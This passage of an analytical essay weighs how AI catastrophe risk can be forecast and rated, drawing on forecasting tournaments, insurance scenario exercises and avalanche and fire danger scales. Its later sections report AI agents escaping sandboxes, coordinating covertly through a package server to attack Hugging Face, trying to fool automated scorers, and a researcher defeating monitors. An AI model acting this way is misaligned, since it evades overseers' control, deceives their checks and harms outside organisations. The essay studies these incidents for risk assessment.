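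It therefore matters a lot whether the forecaster who says 2% or the one who says 0.2% is right. The usual way to score forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950. For a yes-or-no question it is

score = (forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. Somebody who always says 50% gets 0.25.

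| Forecast | Score if nothing happens | Score if the event occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 |
| 0.2% | 0.000004 | 0.996004 |

The score rewards honesty. If the true probability is q and the forecaster says p, the average score over many questions is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

No forecaster can reduce q(1 − q), which comes from chance. The forecaster's own error is (p − q)², which is zero only when p equals q.

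Squaring the error also means that mistakes about rare events have very little effect on a forecaster's score. A forecaster who says 50% when the true probability is 70% does worse by an average of 0.04 per question than one who says 70%. After 100 such questions, the forecaster who says 70% will be ahead about 98% of the time. A forecaster who says 0.2% when the true probability is 2% is wrong by a factor of ten but loses only 0.000324 per question on average, about 120 times less.

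A year without a grid attack is therefore only weak evidence for the 0.2% forecast over the 2% forecast. Such a year has a probability of 0.998 under the first and 0.98 under the second, so it favours the first by a factor of about 1.02. It would take about 165 such years in a row to favour the first by a factor of 20. Even if 2% is right, there is a 55% chance that 30 years pass without an attack, and the forecaster who said 0.2% would then have the better score despite being wrong by a factor of ten.

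The same tenfold disagreement is easy to settle for common events. If one forecaster gives a certain kind of data theft a 30% chance each month and another gives it 3%, a year with no such thefts is about 50 times as likely under the lower forecast.

### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to forecast threats to humanity was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, it brought together 89 experts on the various threats and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They worked through four stages of forecasting and debate, with rewards for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

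The experts and superforecasters still disagreed after the debate. The experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 12%, while the superforecasters' was about 2%. The superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe about twice as likely as one from AI, whereas the experts considered an AI catastrophe about 50% more likely than a nuclear one.

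Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what AI then achieved.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
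| MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities would get Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible.

The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on long-term risk, so the experts' record doesn't show that they are more likely to be right about catastrophe. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60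 million from experts.

Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This is partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule.

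Most later forecasts also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scores 18 months of predictions, including his own. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 94% by September. Company leaders' predictions were slightly too optimistic but more accurate than most.

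These errors are a reason to raise the forecasters' near-term estimates of catastrophe, since those who expected weak models in 2026 presumably expected dangerous abilities to arrive later than they did. But the risk also depends on safeguards and on whether capable models cause the kind of harm people fear, and an Olympiad medal is poor evidence about either.

### Why argument hasn't closed the gap

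*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a later study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together 22 forecasters and experts with opposing views to try to find out why informed people disagree so much. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was expected to narrow the 20-point gap between them by only about one percentage point. So even people who argue in good faith and agree on what to watch may still be far apart in 2030, because much of their disagreement is about what happens after the next few years.

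Other differences between published figures mostly come from definitions. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a multi-round survey of 272 experts, participants put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10% if business continues as usual. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 2%. The survey counted anything that killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion, so a very bad cyberattack could qualify without killing anyone. The panel counted only events that killed about 800 million people.

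Many publicly stated probabilities are defined even less clearly. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) criticises compressing many interrelated considerations into one "probability of doom". One of his examples is Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Someone can honestly use such a number to convey how worried they are, but an official choosing between precautions would need to know which disaster it refers to and which measures would lower it.

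The forecasts from the panel and the institute's AI models at least specify events and deadlines. The panel estimates a 0.3% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, and the median of the four models in September 2026 was 0.47%. The models' estimate for the following 12 months was only 0.01%. Their figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.14% for the rest of the period to 2030, and of nearly 0.3% between 2030 and 2050. The models' forecasts evidently assume that conditions will become more dangerous, but if no catastrophe happens in 2027, that will be almost no evidence of whether the forecasts are right.

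### AI forecasters

The evidence that AI can forecast well comes from different kinds of questions. Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular contests between AI bots and its own team of professional forecasters. Each contest compares ten professionals with the ten best bots, and a score of 0 means the two groups did equally well. *FutureEval Spring Results* covers 297 questions that resolved between January and May 2026, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by mid-March.

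| Contest | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals' lead over the bots last summer was far too small to be significant. If the teams were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 94% of the time. The contest was therefore a statistical tie, although Wilson presents it in the title as a win for the professionals. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot on the individual leaderboard.

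A second benchmark gives a similar result. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in July 2026. The best of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked slightly above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. The institute cautions that it last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

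Good Judgment, the company that sells the superforecasters' services, rejects the comparison. In *Not So Fast*, it argues that an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even when the news behind the move is uninformative, while superforecasters know when to leave theirs unchanged. It also says that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's client work, although it admits that the sample is small. The company has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its claim that Metaculus' professionals lead by a large margin doesn't fit the results of the two 2026 contests.

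For AI incidents, the subject of the questions probably matters more than which forecaster ranked first. A forecasting record on a few hundred questions about car deliveries and stock listings is good evidence of performance on other questions with plentiful past data and answers that come within months. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) considers AI forecasters at least equal to the best humans on traditional questions, but says that researchers still need to learn how AI performance declines on other kinds. One open problem is conditional forecasting, such as estimating how the chance of a market crash would change if a certain party won an election.

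AI forecasters are cheap to run and can answer thousands of questions every week, including many about small incidents, so they can build up a track record much faster than a panel of experts. But thousands of weekly forecasts of a catastrophe that never happens would add very little information, because they would all be about the same event.

### Incidents that happen often enough to count

Between car deliveries and the death of a tenth of humanity, there are many AI incidents that forecasters could reasonably learn to predict. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked its panel about some of them, including smaller harms from AI, financial losses from cybercrime and when a major government would restrict the release of a model. Cybercrime losses are a particularly good subject because they produce a new figure every year, so forecasters find out how wrong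 they were and by how much. (The next section covers the near misses of 2026, which could add further data.)

Whether such a forecast can be scored depends on its wording as well as its subject. In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, but that more advanced uses of AI in attacks were unlikely before 2025. The timing held up well. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to target about 30 organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. The forecast of volume cannot be scored, because the agency gave no number of attacks and nobody can say how many would have happened without AI.

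Forecasters can also estimate probabilities that depend on conditions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

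At least part of that condition was already true. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* adds that most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The experts also thought that better model safeguards and mandatory screening of DNA orders could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%.

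This is close to what a hazard rating would use. Testers can observe whether a model has the ability and whether the safeguards are in place, and their findings about ability turned out to be more reliable than the experts' guesses. The experts estimate how much each condition matters. Nobody can check the fivefold increase from 0.3% to 1.5% in any reasonable time, because even at 1.5% a year, such an epidemic would occur about once in 67 years.

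### Pricing a disaster without predicting it

Insurers normally set prices using past losses, which makes AI risks hard for them to price. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) describes insurers pulling back from covering AI. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophic incident could exceed the insurance available.

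Terrorism once posed a similar problem, and the United States found a partial solution. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) describes this solution and proposes copying it for AI. Each year, the Treasury writes a detailed attack scenario and makes insurers estimate what it would cost. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane full of fuel over data centres in Virginia, and at about the same time malware disables a large cloud provider. The Treasury supplies the crash coordinates, the types of building affected and the assumption that cloud services return within a week.

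Each insurer then calculates its losses, including property damage and disability claims. It also calculates how much it would pay before government coverage began and how much the government would cover. A statistical contractor combines the answers and removes the companies' names. In one earlier exercise about an attack on nuclear power plants, losses totaled more than $240 billion.

Taking part has been compulsory since 2017 for all but small insurers, and at least 90% respond. Estimates suggest that more than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 firms in the 2023 scenario exercises of Lloyd's, the insurance market. The whole terrorism programme costs the government between $4 million and $7 million a year.

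An AI version would need people who can write technically plausible scenarios, insurers with the staff to price them, and a law requiring the insurers to respond. The insurers would estimate the damage on the assumption that the disaster has happened, so they would not need a base rate. This avoids the question of how likely a disaster is, on which people worried about AI and sceptics disagree most.

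If a precaution is cheap enough, officials can still decide to buy it without knowing which forecast is right. Suppose an AI disaster would cost $240 billion, like the attack on the nuclear plants, and a $100 million precaution would halve its yearly chance. The precaution pays for itself if that chance is above 0.083%, or about 1 in 1,200. Forecasters who say 2% and forecasters who say 0.2% should both favor buying it, so officials don't have to wait 165 years to find out who is right. If the precaution cost $1 billion, the break-even chance would be 0.83%, and the decision would depend on which forecast was right.

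Carpenter and colleagues accept that AI disasters could be much larger than a terrorist attack, that they could be global, and that one could set off others. A scenario with a crash site and a one-week outage is far easier to price than a failure that spreads through banks, hospitals and power grids at once. But they argue that much of the damage would be of familiar kinds, whatever caused it, and that terrorism also looked uninsurable in the autumn of 2001.

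Insurers are currently retreating from AI coverage, which could also distort their answers. An insurer that excludes AI damage could truthfully report that even an enormous AI disaster would cost it nothing. The organizers of an AI exercise would therefore have to ask about losses to the whole economy, which insurers know less about than their own policies.

Carpenter and colleagues also expect the discipline of insurance to restrain exaggerated fears, which seems only partly right. Insurers can show that a frightening scenario would do less damage than people assume, but they have to price whichever scenario the Treasury gives them, and the exercise doesn't include estimating how likely it is. If officials wrote about rogue AI one year and a failed software update the next, the estimated loss might rise or fall a hundredfold while the real danger stayed the same.

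Past experience can also mislead people when they choose scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the theory behind the proposal, calls this the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from what has already happened. The paper treats unlisted catastrophes as the main limit on current risk analysis, ahead of missing probabilities, and proposes generating and refining scenarios systematically. This can be useful even if the cost estimates are rough, because writing down how an attack would unfold may reveal a weakness that a company can fix this year.

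## Can a hazard rating be shown to be right or wrong?

Forecasters who give probabilities eventually get a score, at least on questions about common events. A rater who publishes a 4 names no event and no date, so critics can object that nothing could show the 4 to be wrong. The rater could treat a disaster as confirmation and attribute the absence of one to luck.

This is a fair objection to the Doomsday Clock, whose settings have no definitions. A scale with defined levels is open to three tests:

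1. Serious harm should be more frequent at higher levels than at lower ones.
2. Raters who work independently from the same evidence should arrive at the same level.
3. The level should have risen before incidents happened.

These are tests of the scale over many ratings. A year without an incident doesn't refute a level 4 rating for that year, just as a week without an incident doesn't refute a forecast that gave one a 5% chance.

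### How long it takes to tell level 3 from level 4

Suppose serious AI incidents happen once every two years on average at level 3 and once a year at level 4. Suppose also that they happen independently and at a steady average rate within each level (a Poisson process). Researchers can then work out how many years of data they would need at each level to show that incidents are more frequent at level 4.

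1. They choose how much error to accept. A common choice is a 5% chance of seeing a difference that isn't there and an 80% chance of detecting one that is. On the bell curve, these correspond to 1.645 and 0.842 standard deviations, which add up to 2.487.
2. After T years at each level, they expect T/2 incidents at level 3 and T at level 4. Larger counts vary more by chance, but taking square roots evens this out. The square root of a Poisson count has a standard deviation of about 0.5, unless the count is very small.
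3. The difference between two such square roots has a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.707.
4. The expected difference therefore has to be at least 2.487 × 0.707 = 1.76.
5. The expected difference is √T − √(T/2), or 0.293 × √T. This reaches 1.76 when √T is 6, so T is 36.

Researchers would need roughly 36 years at each level, or 72 years of ratings. Over that time, they would expect 18 incidents at level 3 and 36 at level 4. After only five years at each level, there would be a 23% chance that at least as many incidents had occurred at level 3 as at level 4, even though level 4 was twice as dangerous.

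Levels that are further apart are easier to tell apart. If incidents came once in ten years at level 2 and once a year at level 4, the same method suggests that about seven years of observation at each level would be enough to distinguish them, though the method is less accurate with so few incidents. A hospital that has to decide what to do differently at level 4 than at level 3 would have to wait longer for evidence, because those levels are closer together.

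Avalanche services avoid this problem because they rate many regions every day. A service that rates 100 regions daily through a 150-day winter issues 15,000 ratings. These ratings are not independent, since one storm can load slopes in twenty neighbouring regions, but a few winters include many storms. The danger level also changes within weeks, so researchers can compare days rated 3 with days rated 4 in the same valley.

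A global AI rating treats the world as one region, because the same models are available almost everywhere. Its level would probably rise over the years, so most of the time at level 4 would come after the time at level 3. If the later years had more incidents, this might be because more people were using AI. Separate ratings for hospitals, banks and power companies would give researchers more to compare, but a flaw in a model they all use could cause incidents in every sector.

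A useful rating could fail the first test because people act on it. If developers pause training or secure their networks in response to a level 4 rating, harm may be no more frequent at level 4 than at level 3. Researchers would have to record these precautions as well as the incidents.

### What near misses could add

The required time shrinks in proportion as incidents become more frequent. Researchers could, for example, count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. If there were 12 near misses a year at level 3 and 24 at level 4, researchers would need only 18 months at each level.

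AI agents already supply such events. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model instructed to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub, a public code site. They were a harmless improvement to a training method, which other people then used. In a later trial of new safeguards, the model issued a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on a machine, but the command timed out.

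Near misses are useful for testing a rating only if they become more common when serious harm does. Small avalanches, for example, can be more frequent on a day at level 2 than at level 3. A record of near misses therefore needs to show how bad each one could have been.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has made a start with *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. It grades each agent's overreach and deception by the oversight people would have needed to catch or stop it. In five cases the agent did something that could have fooled the user even on closer review, but no agent effectively disabled monitors or erased evidence from the logs. Cases of that kind would get higher grades, and they would be more alarming than a few extra cases in the lower ones.

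The same list shows how reporting distorts the count. Of the 24 cases that METR found in public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the reports that accompany new models, and 3 from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic may have published more, so the counts don't establish that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR warns that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch.

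Counts of incidents also rise when people start looking for them. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A week after disclosing its role, OpenAI (2026) wrote that it was finding "a small number of cases" in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that OpenAI had acknowledged dozens more incidents by late September. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that it disclosed six in one day and introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

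A rating could itself cause this kind of bias. Suppose there are 24 near misses a year at both level 3 and level 4, but companies report a quarter of them at level 3 and half at level 4, because the higher level makes everyone more watchful. The public record would then list 6 a year at level 3 and 12 at level 4. The rating would appear to pass the first test, even though near misses are equally common at both levels.

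Secrecy distorts the count in the other direction, by keeping near misses out of it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI was not required to publish as much as it did about the July Hugging Face attack. In a September letter to US Senate leaders, the advocacy group ARI and 19 other organisations complained that AI developers had disclosed too little about cases in which unreleased models escaped human control (ARI, 2026). Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, doubts that there will be another warning as clear as the July attack, because future groups of agents could hide their activity better. If they do, the number of recorded near misses could fall while the danger rises.

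Companies could remove some of the bias by running the same monitor over a fixed-size random sample of agent logs each month and publishing the number of incidents per million runs. When they improved the monitor, they would have to run the new version on old logs too. OpenAI improved its monitor's ability to spot the behaviour seen in July, so its counts from before and after are not comparable. Better investigations would also help by identifying the conditions that a hazard rating describes. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists what METR wants them to establish, including which models were involved, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

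### Would two teams give the same level?

The second test doesn't require any incidents, so a rating service could begin it in its first month. The service would give two teams the same file of test results, user figures and safeguard reports, and each team would assign a level without seeing the other's.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one level is common. Suppose each team gives level 3 to 80% of the files and level 4 to the rest. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would still agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree on 80% of the files, the standard correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

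(0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

so they have achieved little more than a third of the agreement that was possible beyond chance.

METR (2025) did something close to a second rating when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal review and interviews with key staff. The review is a valuable check, but the test needs a blind comparison, and METR's reviewers started from Anthropic's conclusions. Two raters could also agree because they share a flaw. METR uses a Claude model to place each incident within its severity grade, and two teams that relied on the same model would probably agree even where it was wrong.

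The Hugging Face attack shows how one event can support different ratings. In its first account, on 21 July, OpenAI said the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' messages and reasoning. Cotra, one of the investigators, reports that the agents had already found a way to work out the answers, and that most of those that attacked did so to learn how to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's August account also describes agents that kept attacking days after finding the right answer. Tampering with the records used to judge agents is a bigger worry for anyone rating loss of control than ordinary cheating such as stealing answers, because people rely on the same kind of records to catch the agents.

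### What was public before July 2026

The events of 2026 allow a rough trial of the third test. The first public sign of the attack came on 16 July, when Hugging Face disclosed a break-in. By then, a rater could have known the following:

- **December 2025:** OpenAI was planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk, according to Coulton (2025), in *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose 'High' Risk*.
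- **February 2026:** The UK AI Security Institute estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months.
- **April 2026:** Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to get through the institute's small, weakly defended network.
- **May 2026:** OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covered models that the company had released, but internal ones only "in some cases".
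- **May 2026:** METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It found that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected such deployments to become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months".
- **June 2026:** METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described how one of its researchers, playing the part of a misbehaving model inside Anthropic, had disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort.

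Other findings in the same reports were reassuring. METR judged that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to stop it. The agents were much weaker at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. They still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitoring their reasoning was likely to work.

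### What happened inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a dated account of the attack. The company was running ExploitGym, a very difficult test of hacking skill, on several models. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was mainly responsible for the attack. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the attack.

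Agents that were supposed to work alone used a software package server as a message board. They exploited flaws in the server to reach the internet, then searched other companies' systems for help with their tasks. According to Cotra, about 1,200 agents communicated through the message board, and 700 of them worked together to attack Hugging Face. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

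OpenAI had not given these test models the safeguards that its customers' models have. It later found that the normal ChatGPT instructions and tools could make a model over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during the test. OpenAI was also not running its monitors of the models' reasoning. It says the version in use by late August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, had it been running.

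The public learned most of this weeks or months later. The table combines dates from OpenAI, Kahn's article, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).

| Event | When it happened | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent leaves the first message on the package server | 12 May | August |
| An agent first reaches the internet through the server | 26 May | August |
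| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11 and 12 July | 16 July, and OpenAI's role on 21 July |
| OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks | From late July | 18 August |
| Agents go beyond their instructions on US government websites | Summer | 25 September |
| Another agent gets out of its sandbox | 20 September | 25 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for the first pause: the attack and early evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might be Critical for cyber security. OpenAI added stronger isolation and required monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which its more capable models used tools.

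The agent that got out on 20 September was doing an information-search task when it found that it could send questions to a public chatbot through a DNS resolver, the service that turns website names into numerical addresses. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports how long it ran. OpenAI's August targets were to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a problem, and to pause the activity if staff couldn't rule out a real problem within the next 30 minutes. The company again stopped training its most capable models, and Kahn reports that it planned to resume only after confirming that it had closed the hole and testing the system further. In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment and the resumption of training.

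ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed autonomous cyberattacks by their models, although Anthropic's and Meta's models had been given internet access, deliberately or by mistake.

### Would the level have risen first?

A cyber rating would probably have risen in April. The look-up table in the worked example gives level 1 to any model that can't break into even a weak network. Mythos Preview could break into one, so it would have been at level 1, 2 or 3, depending on who could use it and how well its safeguards held. Any rise would have come about three months before the attack.

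But the table would have led readers to worry about criminals using a released model, whereas the July attack came from an internal model in a test with reduced safeguards. The table rates staff-only access as the safest kind, so an internal model in the "weak" capability class gets only a 2, even with a large safeguard gap.

A separate rating for loss of control would have done better. Suppose level 3 begins where agents could start a small rogue deployment, and level 4 where they could keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR's May report would have supported a 3, with a warning that 4 might not be far off. But nobody can say whether that 3 would have been a rise, because METR's exercise was a pilot and there was no earlier assessment to compare it with.

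The third test is also too easy to pass when capabilities keep improving. If a rating goes up every six months, any incident will come within six months of a rise, whatever caused the incident. The test is informative only if it also counts rises that no incident followed and incidents that happened while the rating was steady or falling.

September is a harder test in this respect. By late August, anyone could read about the attack and OpenAI's new safeguards. A rater who trusted the company's account of the safeguards might have lowered the level a few weeks before the next escape. Keeping the level high until outsiders had tested them would have been the better decision, but the high level would have been a response to July's attack rather than an early warning of the first one.

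Hindsight makes all these reconstructions look more convincing than they should. METR's May report now stands out because agents later did something similar to what it described. In June, a careful rater could have cited the reassuring parts of the same report and left the level unchanged. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Cotra was one of the two researchers who led that report, so few outsiders can have known the evidence better. Even so, Cotra lists five surprising things about the attack, including its scale, and found it far more severe than expected.

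People inside OpenAI also missed the significance of what they saw. One team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who dealt with the server's failure in early July did not know the board existed or understand what the agents' messages meant. OpenAI now thinks that some of these signals should have led to an earlier response. The other model's GitHub post was public before OpenAI explained it, and other people copied the training method in it, but they had no obvious way of knowing that the model had escaped a sandbox to post it.

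Raters could reduce hindsight bias by working from a file of evidence that ends on 30 June 2026, mixed in with files from quieter months. Human experts would recognise the date, but an AI model whose training data ended before July could rate the files without knowing what happened next. For future incidents, a rating service could publish its rules and each month's level in advance. It would also have to define a serious incident beforehand and state how soon one must follow a rise in the level for the rise to count as a warning.

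## Do people understand hazard ratings and act on them?

An AI rating could pass all three tests of accuracy and still do little good, because people might misread it or have no useful way to respond. Avalanche and fire services have dealt with this problem for decades. Research on their ratings suggests that people can misjudge what a level means and still follow the advice attached to it. They are much less likely to follow advice that is expensive or inconvenient.

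### How skiers read the five levels

In spring 2019, Canadian researchers ran an online survey of people who ski, snowshoe, climb or ride snowmobiles in the backcountry of Canada and the United States. They analysed 3,195 responses, nearly all from people who already used avalanche bulletins.

Slightly more than two-thirds of these users could list all five danger levels in order from memory. The share was highest, at 93%, among people with professional training and more than 20 days out each winter. It was 32% among people with no training and ten days or fewer.

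The researchers also asked people to place each level on a line from 0 (no avalanche hazard) to 100 (widespread large avalanches that reach the valley floor). About 65% spaced the levels roughly evenly, and 28% drew steps that got smaller towards the top. Only 7% drew steps that got larger, which is the closest to how the danger really rises, and people with professional training were no more likely to do so. Estimates from *On the correlation between the forecast avalanche danger and avalanche risk taken* (Winkler, Schmudlach and colleagues, 2021) and from several other teams range from a twofold to a fourfold increase per level. A skier who puts level 3 at 50 and level 4 at 70 thinks the danger is only 1.4 times as high at level 4.

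This error seems to affect decisions less than one would expect. When the researchers asked how each level affects the decision to go out, 91% said that level 5 would keep them at home, and 62% said that both 4 and 5 would. People who misjudged the spacing between levels gave much the same answers as people who didn't. The researchers suggest that the travel advice printed next to each level may guide decisions more than people's sense of how the levels compare. If so, an AI rating could work for people who don't know how much worse a 4 is than a 3, if the advice for each level is good.

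Survey answers may differ from behavior, but there is some evidence about actual trips. Eyland (2018) compared permit requests and parking data in Canada's Glacier National Park with the avalanche bulletins. Visitors treated level 4 as significantly more dangerous than levels 2 and 3, but they treated those two much alike, which is worrying because many people die at level 3.

*Tracking the slopes* (Schäfer, Techel and colleagues, 2026) models ski-touring activity in Switzerland from more than 6,800 GPS tracks and 8 million clicks on a touring website. A University of Zurich summary with the same title reports that predicted activity shifts to the pre-Alps, the lower mountains to the north, when the avalanche danger level rises from 2 to 3. Many skiers apparently go somewhere else instead of staying at home. They also click on riskier tours than the ones they go on, so an experiment that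 measured only what people look at would overstate the risks they take.

### Fire danger signs before and after 2022

Fire ratings reach a much broader public, including many people who never chose to learn about them. Kington's *Social Research Summary* covers the research behind Australia's 2022 reform: a national survey of 5,430 people in 2018, 48 focus groups, and a second survey of 5,408 people in 2019.

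In the 2018 survey, 93% of respondents recognised the rating system when they saw it, but 52% thought it predicted how likely a fire was rather than how dangerous one would be. Only 37% used it to plan their days in summer, and only 34% had ever acted on a rating. Many didn't know what they were supposed to do, particularly at ratings in the middle of the scale.

| Rating before the reform | Share who knew the right response |
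|---|---|
| Low-moderate to high | 56% |
| Very high to severe | 24% |
| Extreme | 33% |
| Catastrophic | 72% |

The focus groups help to explain the results in the table. Participants merged levels that seemed to call for the same behaviour, and almost none thought they had to do anything until the arrow on the sign passed the midpoint. Most wanted three or four levels, and supported more only if each called for a different action. This is a good argument against including a level in an AI rating if it gives nobody anything new to do.

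However, people can understand a warning and still not leave. *Research gives insight into community bushfire response in Australia* (Whittaker and Taylor, 2019) describes a survey of 549 people threatened or affected by the 2017 fires in New South Wales, and interviews with 113 residents. Of those surveyed, 88% found warnings of "catastrophic" fire danger easy to understand. After receiving one, 63% discussed it with family, friends or neighbours, but only 12% left for a safer place. Many interviewees thought it was impractical to leave before there was a fire.

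The evidence from after the reform is much weaker. About a year after the new signs appeared, RACQ, a motoring club and insurer, surveyed 399 people and found that 60% could not match all the colours to the right ratings (*Queenslanders urged to understand their bushfire risk*). Jones (2024), in *Trust but Verify*, surveyed 136 residents on the western edge of Canberra and found that 62% knew what the rating was for, while 33% thought it gave the likelihood of a fire. This result is better than the 52% of 2018, but we can't tell from the comparison whether the reform worked, because Jones recruited a small group in one city, many of whom had experience of bushfires.

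People still tend to leave late. According to Southern Riverina News' *Victorians risk lives by delaying evacuation*, 88% of respondents to the latest survey by Victoria's Country Fire Authority (CFA) agreed that leaving early was safest, but 81% would not leave until a fire was threatening. For *Compliance with preparedness and early evacuation guidelines*, Hovart, Morrison and colleagues (2026) interviewed 28 residents of a Victorian community after a fire in 2024. The residents had prepared in several ways and took the warnings seriously, but they did not leave early. They combined the official advice with other information and kept reassessing the danger for themselves.

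Parliament of Victoria's *2026 summer fires across Victoria* (2026), the report of an official inquiry, concludes that years of "leave early" messages contributed to a marked fall in deaths. One person died in the 2026 fires, compared with more than 170 on Black Saturday in 2009. The inquiry also credits the state's warning app, which sent specific warnings once fires were burning. The two disasters differ in too many ways for anyone to work out how many lives the "leave early" messages saved, and the daily rating was only one part of that messaging.

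### Levels, probabilities and descriptions of damage

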